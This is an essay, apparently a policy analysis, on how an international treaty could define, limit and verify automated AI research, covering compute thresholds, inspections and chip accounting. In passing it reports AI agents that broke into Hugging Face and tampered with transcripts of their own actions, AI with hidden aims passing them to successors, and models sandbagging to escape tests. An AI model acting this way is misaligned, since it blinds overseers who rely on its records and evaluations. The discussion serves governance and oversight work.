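AI can also help to design better chips, but factories take years to build, so the authors worry more about software. Many technologies help to improve themselves a little, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers, but people still do much of that work. If AI did all the research, every improvement would enlarge the research workforce. The authors estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such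 companies employ now.

Supporters of central control worry that a small lead could become a huge one. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. A automates its research and progresses ten times as fast, and B does the same six months later. By then A has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. B might copy or steal some of A's methods, which would narrow the gap. But Chan and colleagues warn that a government that expected its rival to gain such a lead might threaten or attack it first.

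They also worry that as people do less of the research, fewer will know enough to notice when something is wrong, and that an AI system with hidden aims could build those aims into its successor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions, which an overseer would need as evidence. In a report quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic warned that rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

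Competition makes it hard for any company or country to stop alone. Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Investors add to the pressure to continue. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build self-improving AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

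### How strong the loop is now

The loop could slow because good ideas become harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more.

For the first of these, Chan and colleagues use a number called *r*, which measures how much progress extra research effort brings once the easier ideas are gone. When AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

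"No other bottleneck" is a big assumption. The paper acknowledges that the evidence on compute is mixed. If useful experiments must grow with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. The paper has no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress can already sustain itself, meaning that it would accelerate even if companies stopped adding people and chips. They estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising.

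A rough calculation helps to explain the 15 per cent. Their figures imply that if researchers halve the compute needed to reach a given capability, and then use the saved compute for a better model, its score rises by about 4.5 points. If each such advance also makes the next one twice as hard to find, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research productivity to keep up the pace. If each point raised productivity by 15 per cent, they would multiply it by about 1.9, which is nearly enough. At 9 per cent a point, they would multiply it by only about 1.5, and progress would slow down unless the company hired more people or bought more chips.

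The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about what would happen after full automation, while the second estimates what is happening now. Both rely on poor data. The 9 per cent figure comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which people are not very good at judging. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI might become very good at improving training code without becoming much better at other work. But *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes a second loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research.

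There is no good evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun, and it may never happen. But the feedback loop of AI improving AI appears to be strengthening, and outsiders have few ways to measure it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes however that some observers see the use of AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

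A drafter must say what the rule applies to, but can do so without settling this argument. The four main candidates are the compute that goes into a model, the share of research that AI does, what AI can do in tests, and the pace of progress.

### Defining it by training compute

Compute is the usual choice in draft treaties, and several laws already use it.

| Text | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
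|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^21 | Developers must follow safety regulations |
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes systemic risk and adds duties |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developers must disclose safety practices and report serious incidents |

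The first draft, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban training models with 10^24 FLOP or more, a hundredth of the compute at which the two American state laws start requiring paperwork. Companies could not train new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, though people could keep using existing ones.

The rule also needs to define its unit of computation carefully. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but companies mostly train large models with 16-bit or shorter numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. Read literally, his limit would not count those operations. MIRI's model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this by using either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It also caps further training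 of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, since a developer could otherwise keep improving an old model indefinitely.

A limit on training also misses most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Under a reporting threshold of 10^22, a company could run a thousand experiments of 10^21 each without reporting any of them. The MIRI treaty partly closes this gap by counting a large search over training settings as a training run. But it does not count the compute a company uses to run finished models as researchers, which matters most for the loop. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies use for this.

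Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as limit compute, because they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If AI doubled the pace of the research that reduces compute needs, it would fall to a ninth. Their treaty covers research on better ways of making frontier models, training methods suited to ordinary computers, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. An international agency would decide which of this work to ban and which only to monitor.

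The treaty's definition of training methods leaves out prompting, the instructions people give to a finished model. That is probably sensible, because nobody could police prompting. But a company can turn the same model into a better automated researcher by giving it better instructions and software tools.

Timing is also a problem for this plan. Writing in 2025, Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could do much of the research, because after that a treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as which new ones they train. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude, its AI model, led a quarter of the company's research. Anyone drafting the treaty now should probably assume that it needs rules on running models too.

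### Defining it by the share of research that AI does

A rule based on activity would apply once AI systems did more than a stated share of a company's AI research. This comes closer to the concern and would also cover a small company that trained no large model of its own.

Deciding what to count is difficult. Suppose a laboratory completes a hundred tasks in a week. AI does eighty that would each take a person an hour, and people do twenty that take twenty hours each. AI has done 80 per cent of the tasks but 17 per cent of the work measured in hours. Real figures also depend on what is counted. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, about three times the share of research that it said Claude led in August.

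Companies could also lower the number without reducing the danger. If the limit were 25 per cent, a company at 30 per cent could hire people to do routine tasks until the share fell. Or it could ask an engineer to sign off on each project and then call it human-led. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking several figures instead, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on capital rather than people, and how often AI systems subvert their overseers. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once.

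### Defining it by results on research tasks

Another option is to test the model. The rule would apply if the model could do certain AI research tasks as well as an expert, whether or not the company uses it for research. Governments could run this test before the company starts using the model, whereas they can measure the model's share of research only afterwards.

Which models the rule covered would depend heavily on the tasks in its test. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems can now do research tasks that take experts hours or days, and that one automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete. Cunningham and colleagues find in recent system cards that models mostly beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but rarely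 solve complex debugging problems. A test that asked models to improve programs would already cover several of them. If the test used complex debugging problems instead, a government might wait years for a model that passed, even if companies had automated much of their research by then.

A drafter could deal with this by testing both kinds. Passing the first might trigger a duty to report, and passing both might trigger an outside examination. The tests would still have to change as models improved, and a model that deliberately did badly could escape the rule.

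### Defining it by a speed-up

The danger is that progress becomes too fast, so a rule could measure the speed of progress directly. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. GovAI's summary of their paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, calls this a "speed limit". Such a rule would not apply to a company that used AI everywhere but gained little from it.

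Nobody agrees on how to measure the speed-up. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated a figure of about 4 with the company's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not always mean more progress.

Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about what these figures would mean if they were right. Anthropic estimated that staff would need roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40 times their normal productivity, before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about 5 times would be enough, which is close to the roughly 4 times Anthropic observed.

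A rule triggered by a measured speed-up may also take effect too late. To avoid false alarms, a treaty would probably require the speed-up to last for perhaps six months. If progress had become ten times faster, the company would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in five years.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's figures show how widely these definitions can differ. According to the company's index, the share of its AI research that Claude led, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August (Chan and colleagues, citing the same index, give 1 per cent for March). Yet Anthropic reported in its September system card that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

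| Definition | Possible trigger | Would it have applied to Anthropic by September? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^24 FLOP | Almost certainly, since weaker models of 2025 were above it |
| Share of research | AI leads more than 20 per cent | Yes |
| Test results | As good as experts at AI research | It depends on the tasks |
| Speed-up | Progress at twice the earlier pace, sustained | No |

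The two findings can both be true. Suppose research tasks are done one after another and AI does 26 per cent of the work instantly. The rest takes as long as before, so the whole takes 74 per cent of the time and progress is only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace. In practice, AI also helps people with the tasks they still lead, but it creates delays too. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become Anthropic's bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it.

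Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings for the index. At present an AI company may want to look as automated as possible to impress investors. If a treaty imposed duties at 20 per cent, the same company would have a reason to report 19 per cent. Self-reported figures may therefore be too unreliable for a treaty unless outsiders can check how the company rated its own work.

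### Ordinary coding help

The simplest wording, a ban on using AI to improve AI, would also forbid an enormous amount of normal programming. Google says it uses AI in almost all of its work that involves writing code. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Someone who uses it to fix a bug in a free software library may be improving a tool that every AI company relies on.

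Broad wording would also cover work that the treaty should encourage. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that found better solutions than people did to a problem in AI safety research. A treaty that stopped such research while companies kept improving their models by hand might make AI more dangerous.

A narrower rule could leave out anyone who is not developing a frontier model, and any work that does not change how such a model learns. It could also distinguish between an AI system that helps a person with an experiment and one that decides which experiments to do. A possible definition is:

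> "Automated AI research" means work in which AI systems choose, run and judge experiments on the training of a frontier model without a person approving each experiment.

Under this definition, an engineer could ask a chatbot to write the code for an experiment. But if the engineer's company left a thousand agents to try out training methods over a weekend and keep whatever worked, that would count as automated AI research.

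The word "approves" is the rule's weak point, because an engineer who approved 5,000 experiments in an eight-hour day would have less than six seconds for each. The treaty could require companies to report how many experiments each reviewer approves, and treat approval above a certain rate as no approval. The limit would be arbitrary, but inspectors could check each reviewer's rate against the company's logs more easily than they could judge whether the reviewer had been paying attention. "Frontier model" would also need a measurable definition. A compute threshold is useful here because inspectors could use it to identify which companies the rule covers without measuring their research.

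### Banning superintelligence instead

Some campaigners would rather ban the systems that AI-driven improvement might produce than regulate the improvement itself. Miotti's treaty limits compute, but it also forbids human-level AI and superintelligence, civilian or military, however little compute they need. He argues that companies know their systems could be very dangerous but cannot stop racing one another. The ban could end once the agency enforcing the treaty had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a similar prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

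A ban of this kind has an advantage over a rule on self-improvement because it would cover a company that might reach superintelligence with human researchers and far more chips. The ban also makes the treaty's purpose clear to the public, which a rule about approving experiments does not.

It is hard to tell when somebody has broken a rule based on how capable an AI system is. Miotti defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance in "most or all domains", and governments could argue for years about what counts as a domain. His definition of human-level AI, which refers to a wide variety of intellectual tasks, might already cover some chatbots. The MIRI treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for.

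MIRI deals with this by having the parties presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, much as Baruch wanted any unauthorised nuclear plant to be a danger signal in itself. In practice, therefore, the treaty would rely mostly on its limits on compute and research, and the ban would state the purpose of those limits.

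Those limits would have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The abuse could be serious, because the MIRI treaty would let officials interview former AI researchers and monitor where they live and work to check that nobody was doing banned research. Its supporters reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and that a company which built superintelligence could concentrate power far more than the treaty would. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about restrictions. They point out that faster AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years, and that a government might use its power to slow down every company except one it favoured.

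Scher and colleagues say many experts believe there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. If those experts are right, even these harms may be worth accepting. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny will see the treaty as a disaster in itself. Better drafting cannot resolve that disagreement, but the disagreement suggests that a treaty with a broad membership is more likely to begin with automated research, where states can agree on what to monitor even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

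### Pacing the work

Slowing development is an option between reporting and prohibition. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, and proposed a system that would let laboratories in several countries verify that the others had paused too. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company's commitment included slowing down, which would be of little use unless its competitors slowed down too.

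Evaluators could at least collect the evidence that a pacing rule would need. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could share, such as how quickly their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide their research budget between people, experiments and running AI systems. They also suggest a cheap survey in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. If extra researchers would add little without extra compute, the same is probably true of automated researchers, and AI would then speed up its own development less than it appears to.

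Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover research inside companies or do not specify which figures to report. A treaty could therefore begin by requiring those figures from every company that does automated research on a frontier model. It could also require a company to show that its safeguards are adequate before using a model that passes both kinds of research test. A measured speed-up would be a useful backup in case the tests missed something. All these rules should cover models that a company uses only internally, as well as those it sells.

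An actual limit on pace could also favor one country over another. Suppose that the leading American model scores 170 on some agreed scale and the leading Chinese model 160. If neither country may gain more than ten points a year, China can never catch up as long as the United States uses its full allowance. If both must instead stop at 175, China can erase the American lead. Beijing would presumably prefer the ceiling and Washington the annual limit. One compromise would let China gain fifteen points in the first year and the United States ten, and then limit both to ten a year. If both used their full allowance, the American lead would shrink from ten points to five and stay there, and neither country could suddenly pull far ahead.

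## Giving the body powers and setting the reach of its inspections

A treaty can give the body stronger powers over some subjects than others. Rivals will want inspections before they trust a limit on automated AI research, but even a collection of declarations would help with nuclear command.

### Seven powers

The table lists the main options, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the body would do | What it suits | Cost to a state's sovereignty |
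|---|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | Collect accounts of failures and pass them on | Cyberattacks, false alarms in nuclear command | Low: the state decides what to report |
| Set standards | Publish common tests and safety rules | Help with biological and chemical weapons | Low while the standards are voluntary |
| Certify regulators | Audit how well governments oversee their companies | The same, once standards exist | Moderate: outsiders judge its laws, and failing may cost it trade |
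| Inspect | Send staff into data centres and laboratories | Limits on training and on automated AI research | High: foreigners enter sensitive sites |
| License | Allow or refuse each project above a threshold | Frontier models whose dangers testers can judge in advance | High: outsiders can stop a national project |
| Prohibit | Enforce a ban on an activity | Automated nuclear launch, or superintelligence | Low if the state never wanted the activity, otherwise very high |
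| Run the only permitted project | Build frontier AI itself | Systems too dangerous for any one state or company to build | Highest: the state gives up its own frontier projects |

The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in September 2026 is at the weak end of the range of possible powers. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that it has no verification or enforcement. It is better understood as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. Standards can also begin as voluntary. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body that would test frontier models for cyber, biological and other risks. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, companies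 would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but he suggested that this could later become mandatory.

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and several colleagues proposed the certification model in 2023. Under this model, an international organisation would audit governments instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and auditors would check whether its laws and regulator met an international minimum. If a country failed, members would refuse to sell it chips or import products that relied on its AI. Similarly, in civil aviation, a UN agency audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to regulate the airlines.

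Auditors of this kind would mostly read laws and question officials, so they would rarely need to see a company's secrets. This approach suits rules on AI help with weapons, because most governments want their own regulators to catch terrorists. It is much weaker when the government itself is tempted to cheat. A regulator is unlikely to report its own army's secret project, and other countries could not easily stop trading with the United States or China. A certificate also would not show that a country's models were safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think today's tests can certify even a single system as safe. They propose giving a network of such institutes the authority to pause a project if audits reveal unacceptable risks.

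Licensing shifts the burden of proof from inspectors, who would otherwise have to find a violation, to the developer, who cannot start until it has persuaded whoever grants the licence. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would require developers to give positive evidence of safety, but that evidence will often be unclear. A model that fails a test of some dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The treaty would have to say what happens to models whose safety remains unclear, and that choice may matter more than the tests.

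The strongest power proposed for an international body is the exclusive right to develop advanced AI anywhere in the world. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Member states would share the benefits and impose a moratorium on development by everyone else. Another plan, by Miotti and Akash Wasil, puts the boundary at 10^24 FLOP. Tolga Bilge's plan would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

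A single project would end the race among its members, but whoever took control of it would have no rivals. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do not address whether governments would accept the moratorium. Members would still need inspectors to check that nobody was building frontier AI elsewhere.

### Narrow rules and wide access

Suppose a treaty's only prohibition is on training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP without permission. An inspector visits a data centre with 20,000 chips. On Monday the chips translate documents for a bank, on Tuesday they train a weather model, and on Wednesday they train a forbidden model. Because the building looks the same on all three days, the inspector can't be sure about Wednesday without also learning what the chips did on Monday and Tuesday.

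The central difficulty for a narrow mandate is that even if the list of forbidden activities is very short, inspectors may need access to nearly every large data centre to find out whether anyone is doing them. Chemical inspectors have a milder version of this problem when they visit plants that make plastics, because they can at least look for a particular chemical. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* summarises a talk in which Aaron Scher, who helped to write MIRI's treaty plan, acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

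### Declaring chips and data centres

An inspection scheme would begin with each state declaring its large data centres, who owns them and how many AI chips each contains. Very few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare new declarations with the factories' sales records.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records with electricity data, whistleblowers, public information and spying. They reject the easier option of registering only new chips because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, even if they become a tiny share of the world's total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

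Inspectors then have to confirm that the chips are where the owner says they are. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report on verification describes a low-technology method in which inspectors visit, count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras, much as American and Russian inspectors counted missiles. In a high-technology alternative, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. The test works only if the reply comes from that chip. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which covers the same report, warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-funded states.

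### How small a cluster matters

The treaty also needs a minimum size for the clusters that owners must register. A cluster is a group of chips that work together. The time it needs to reach a compute limit is:

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If chips of that speed achieve 40 per cent of it in practice, sixteen of them do 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second.

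| Chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. They chose such a small number because, as the table shows, someone cheating with 16 chips would need five years to reach the proposed ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. With about 80 chips, it would take one year. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 80 would have cost about $2.5 million, which a medium-sized company could afford.

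An owner trying to evade the treaty could also split chips between buildings. Ten hidden clusters of 16 chips would need about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP if they worked together perfectly, or about a year if slow connections halved their efficiency. The treaty should therefore count all the chips one owner controls, as well as the chips at one address.

The five-year training time would also shrink as methods improve. If the compute needed keeps falling to a third each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP now would need only about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and 16 chips could train it in two months. The number of chips that could train it in a year would fall from about 80 now to three after three years and one after four. The inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. That is why they would restrict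 research too, but the falling compute requirement is also a reason to doubt that a very low compute limit can last.

### Monitoring large training runs

Before a large training run, a developer would tell the inspectorate how many chips it planned to use, for how long, and for what kind of model. Inspectors could then check the plan against the data centre's records and electricity use. This works best for the largest projects. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws roughly 130 megawatts, which requires power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. A cluster of sixteen is harder to detect because it draws only about as much power as ten electric heaters.

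Inspectors could keep accounts of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), much as the IAEA keeps accounts of plutonium. At the speeds assumed here, 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, however many chips the owner uses. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A forbidden run could therefore fit into 1 per cent of the month's chip-hours, and an owner could explain a gap of that size as repairs or idle time.

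At a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the same run would take 96 per cent of the month, and no owner could explain that as maintenance. A low limit prevents a larger number of dangerous models but is much harder to verify. Drafters who choose a figure based only on which models are dangerous will miss this tradeoff.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Even accurate accounts would not show whether the owner had described the work truthfully. Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training from running finished models, and give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until better tools exist. For the smaller training runs that their treaty allows, inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods, because a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

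Two companies are working on less intrusive tools, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). Lucid Computing is writing software that runs in a protected part of the chip, checks whether the chip is training a model or running a particular one, and reports only yes or no. Amodo Design repeats parts of the work elsewhere and compares the results. If a company claims that its chips only answered customers' questions with an approved model, inspectors can give the same model some of those questions and compare the answers.

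With the second method, inspectors can repeat a random sample of the recorded jobs. If 1 per cent of those jobs are false, repeating 300 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false job (1 − 0.99^300). But they can repeat only jobs that the owner recorded. Neither method would reveal an undeclared data centre, and both need some cooperation from the company.

Small research jobs are the hardest to detect. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for days or weeks, constantly exchanging data. An experiment of 10^20 FLOP takes 16 chips about four hours, so those chips could run 2,000 of them in a year. A thousand of these experiments would use only 0.1 per cent of the large data centre's computing capacity for a month, and they would be scattered among ordinary customers' jobs. A company could discover a better training method this way without starting a run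 that looked suspicious.

Inspectors might learn more from monitoring researchers than from monitoring chips. *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty with commentary from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon. In 2025 he estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. If several of them left their jobs and moved to the same town, an inspectorate would want to know why. Such monitoring is intrusive, and it will be less informative if AI systems take over more of the research.

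### Inspections on suspicion

Routine visits cover only what states declare, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a member demand a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote to stop it. *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies instead proposes an agency that needs a majority of its council to approve each inspection. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, though none of them has a veto.

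If 15 votes were cast, a suspected state would need eight to block an inspection under the draft and 12 under the chemical rule. The chemical rule is better for catching cheats, but governments may be less willing to sign a treaty that includes it. Even a strong right to request inspections may go unused. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

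Timing would be a bigger problem for AI. The convention lets a host country keep inspectors out of a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP 15 times over, and its owner could copy the finished model and delete the records. Challenge inspections would therefore be more useful for finding undeclared buildings and chips, which take longer to move, than for catching a particular piece of work. Catching that work would require cameras and tamper-proof logs installed beforehand.

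### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that checks that give more assurance also expose more secrets, a trade-off no treaty can remove. A company's model weights and training methods may be worth billions, and its military customers have secrets too. If inspectors copied the weights to study them, the inspectorate would become an attractive target for thieves.

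The choice of inspectors affects how much a state has to fear from inspections. Uppsala University (2026) compares two arrangements. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors came from the rival state. About 30 Americans lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The OPCW instead employs about 100 international civil servants as inspectors. Officials from a rival state will probably be more suspicious and more thorough, and their government will believe them, but they may also be spies. International staff are easier to admit, but the US and Chinese governments might each wonder whom they really worked for. A mixed team is possible, with international staff doing routine checks and nationals of the rival state present when inspectors install equipment.

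Inspections by machine could protect some secrets that inspections by people cannot. Between 1996 and 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that would measure a container of weapons material and show only a red or green light, but governments never used them. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts that decades of talks did not produce a chip design both sides trusted, because each feared that the other's spies had hidden something in it.

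The same suspicion already affects AI. Free Times notes that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states could get around this suspicion by using simple hardware built only for verification, together with a data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could test a claim without revealing the data behind it. A simple device should be easier to take apart and examine than a modern AI chip, though a state would still have to trust that the installed device matched the one it examined.

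### What inspectors could use now

| Method | State of development in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, with seals and cameras | Usable now, if states admit inspectors |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Usable now for large data centres, but not for small clusters |
| Locating a chip by the delay in its reply | Possible, but unreliable against a state that tampers with chips |
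| Software on the chip that reports how the owner uses it | In development |
| Repeating samples of the work | In development |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Proposed |
| Detecting many small experiments | No dependable technical method; depends on interviews, whistleblowers and spying |

Harack and colleagues think states could verify agreements about data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools on racks of H100s and publishes the results, including failures. This is a developer's own account, so it may be optimistic.

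That would be too late for a treaty signed this winter. Free Times reports that the US government does not consider the tools mature enough for an international agreement. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, expects a deadly AI accident to drive the two presidents to an emergency deal. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that nobody can yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean switching off data centres. Better tools would let them be useful again. If so, verification research would make a treaty cheaper for the companies it restrained, which gives them some reason to help fund the research.

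Recent proposals differ in how much inspection they need. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed nuclear red lines, human control of cyberattacks and a hotline, none of which requires inspection. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, but governments could agree on that too without opening a data centre to inspectors. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more ambitious in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that states can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI, and that others can verify and independently audit the constraints.

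*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, recommends turning each goal into a concrete claim that someone can check. "No training run at these six sites used more than 10^25 FLOP in March" can be checked in a way that "We keep our AI research under human control" cannot. A drafter could apply this test to every clause of a treaty. The paper acknowledges that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries accept will take more work.

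### Does wide access defeat a narrow mandate?

A government may sign a narrow treaty because it wants to keep control of everything else. If inspectors see which hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies use its data centres, the government has exposed much of what the treaty was supposed to exclude. It may also suspect that the inspectors' findings will later be used to justify rules on privacy, trade or human rights.

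In nuclear governance, the "exclusive purpose" clause stops inspectors from judging anything except the diversion of material, and the Additional Protocol gave them more access without widening what they judge. An AI treaty could be stricter and specify what inspectors may record. They might note the number of chips, the compute that each large job used and whether that job was training, but not customers' names or data. They would examine sensitive files on the owner's premises and leave them there. The body could use its findings only to decide whether somebody had broken the treaty.

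An inspector looking for a forbidden training run might find that a ministry is using the data centre to track a persecuted minority. Under these rules she must say nothing. Many people would find that intolerable, and some inspectors would leak what they found. But if inspectors may report such abuses, the governments that commit them will not let inspectors in, and nobody will find the training run. A narrow exception for an imminent threat to life might be defensible, but a general duty to report wrongdoing would turn the body into a human rights inspectorate, which its members had declined to create.

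Written limits on inspections can also fail. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Newspaper reports of this in 1999 badly damaged the inspectors' reputation. An AI inspectorate would attract at least as much interest from spies. Tools that give only a yes-or-no answer would protect a state better than an inspector's promise, but they are not yet ready.

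Inspecting fewer places is the more dependable response. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, the smallest cluster that could reach it in a year would have about 8,000 chips instead of 80. Inspectors could ignore most universities and ordinary companies, and chip-hour accounts would be far more convincing. The drawback is that people could lawfully train models with up to a hundred times more compute.

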